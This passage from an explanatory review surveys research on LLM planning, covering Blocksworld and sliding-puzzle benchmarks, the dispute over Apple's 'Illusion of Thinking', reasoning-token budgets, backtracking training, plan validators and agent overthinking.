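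In the Grand Challenge, every valid plan was as short as possible, including one with 536 actions. LAMA solved seven of the 33 problems, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none. But Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds, while Corrêa and colleagues gave theirs 30 minutes. The problems also split into independent parts, so a short program could solve them all by digging out each target in turn. Gemini described doing this in its trace.

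This independence no longer holds when two targets are in the same tower. The shortest plan then moves some blocks straight onto the new tower while uncovering others. Gemini solved about as large a share of these problems, but it rarely found a shortest plan, and its plans were usually 25% to 35% too long. It seems to have followed a good procedure rather than searched for the best plan.

The number of reasoning tokens supports this interpretation. On problems it solved, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, regardless of problem type. At that rate, the 536-action plan took about 25,000 tokens. A search would probably have needed more tokens per action as the number of possible plans grew.

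### The models of autumn 2026

*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tested newer models on a four-by-four sliding puzzle. The player moves a blank square around the board until the numbered tiles are in order, and some boards have blocked squares. The models had to return the whole list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback. Each model was given 320 boards, three times each, whose shortest solutions were 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves long.

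The study divides the score into three parts:

SPE = R × Q × E

R is the share of plans in which every move is legal. Q is the share of legal plans that reach the goal. E is the shortest length divided by the actual length, averaged over successful plans.

| Model | R | Q | E | SPE | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 0.830 | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 0.807 | 24.0% |
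| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.745 | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 0.466 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 0.456 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 0.377 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 | 0.8% |

The top three models solved every board on every attempt, so no prompting strategy could improve their success rate, but one could still shorten their plans. Astra's efficiency fell from 0.82 on 30-move boards to 0.63 on 40-move boards. On a separate set of boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, it again solved every board but used an average of 71 more moves than necessary, which more than doubled the length of the plan.

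As in the earlier experiments with state traces, the weaker models are better at following the rules than at reaching the goal. Nearly all of Haiku's plans were legal, but more than 40% of the legal ones missed the goal.

On each of Cheng and Ling's boards, every move of a shortest solution brings some tile closer to its place, so a model never has to make the board look worse before it gets better. The paper leaves boards without this property to other work, and they could be much harder.

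Frontier models also have weaknesses elsewhere. On *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark on topology, such as how objects enclose one another, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level, it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail when problems get complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules.

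"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On the easiest puzzles, the version without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest, accuracy fell to zero with or without it. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the thinking models wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

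Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists an AI model as a co-author. One of its objections was that the models had to write out every move. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and no model could list them all within the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, models did well with 15 disks.

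The objection is right about very tall towers but doesn't explain the whole collapse. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the list would take roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, yet models were already failing. Accumulated errors are a better explanation at this size. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves without an error only about 36% of the time. Asking for a program that prints the moves tests whether the model knows the algorithm, while Apple's task also tested whether it could carry the algorithm out.

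Lawsen's other objection was decisive. Apple had counted the models' failures on unsolvable versions of one puzzle as errors. In that puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left together. It has no solution when the boat holds three and there are six or more pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a rerun from July 2025, supported parts of both arguments. Models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages, so output limits weren't the only cause. But when the researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

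Later results make a fixed limit on plan length implausible. In Corrêa's test, several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729. There is better support for Apple's observation that accuracy can drop suddenly. In the Grand Challenge, Gemini 3 Pro went from nearly always finding a shortest plan to nearly always failing once plans passed about 500 actions.

### Thinking less on the same budget

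Apple's result on easy puzzles suggests that the reasoning these models are trained to write is sometimes unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested this by filling in the thinking section of a model's response with a sentence saying that the thinking was done, so that the model went straight to writing its solution. When both methods were limited to about 700 tokens on a set of competition math problems, skipping the thinking scored 51.3%, compared with 28.9% for ordinary thinking.

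The solution could still contain worked steps, so this was closer to a short chain of thought than to direct prompting. The advantage was largest with small token budgets, where a long trace can run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. A planner with a tight limit on time or tokens might benefit too, but the study tested math, programming and formal proofs.

### What survives of search and ReAct

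A reasoning model can do some of a search program's work in its trace by trying a step, detecting a problem and going back. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to do this. They used VAL to identify failures in the model's attempted plans, then turned these failures into training examples of when to go back and to which step.

The resulting model solved 50.4% of the Blocksworld test problems, compared with 29.4% for a version trained only on correct plans. (The abstract gives a smaller gain of 13 points.) Backtracking seems to account for only part of the improvement, since it contributed to a little over 11% of the nearly 700 solutions that only the new model found. The rest may come from training on a wider variety of partial plans.

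An outside checker such as VAL is still useful for models trained to reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa's 360 problems, and without VAL a user would have had no reliable way to tell which. A user who finds a failure can ask the model again or give the problem to a conventional planner.

Asking the model to check itself is a poor substitute, at least with ordinary models. In one experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. Illegal actions ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and the share of runs that used up their budget rose from 0.6% to 15%. The researchers recommend a validator that blocks illegal actions, but they haven't tested whether the agents would then recover.

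A reasoning model doesn't need a ReAct prompt to make it write thoughts between actions, but it still needs ReAct's observations. For example, it has to act and read the result to determine whether a radar file is corrupted.

Some agents interact too little with their environment. *The Danger of Overthinking*, a 2025 study by Cuadron, Li and colleagues, examined 4,018 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. A language model rated how much each agent relied on its own reasoning instead of interacting with the software. Some agents kept planning without acting, some issued several actions without waiting for the results, and some gave up because they predicted that a fix would fail. Runs with higher ratings succeeded less often, and reasoning models were rated higher than models not trained to reason.

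Hard bugs could cause both long deliberation and failure, so the correlation alone doesn't show that overthinking causes the failures. But when the researchers ran an agent several times with a low reasoning setting and kept the attempt with the least overthinking, performance improved by almost 30% and computing costs fell by 43%.
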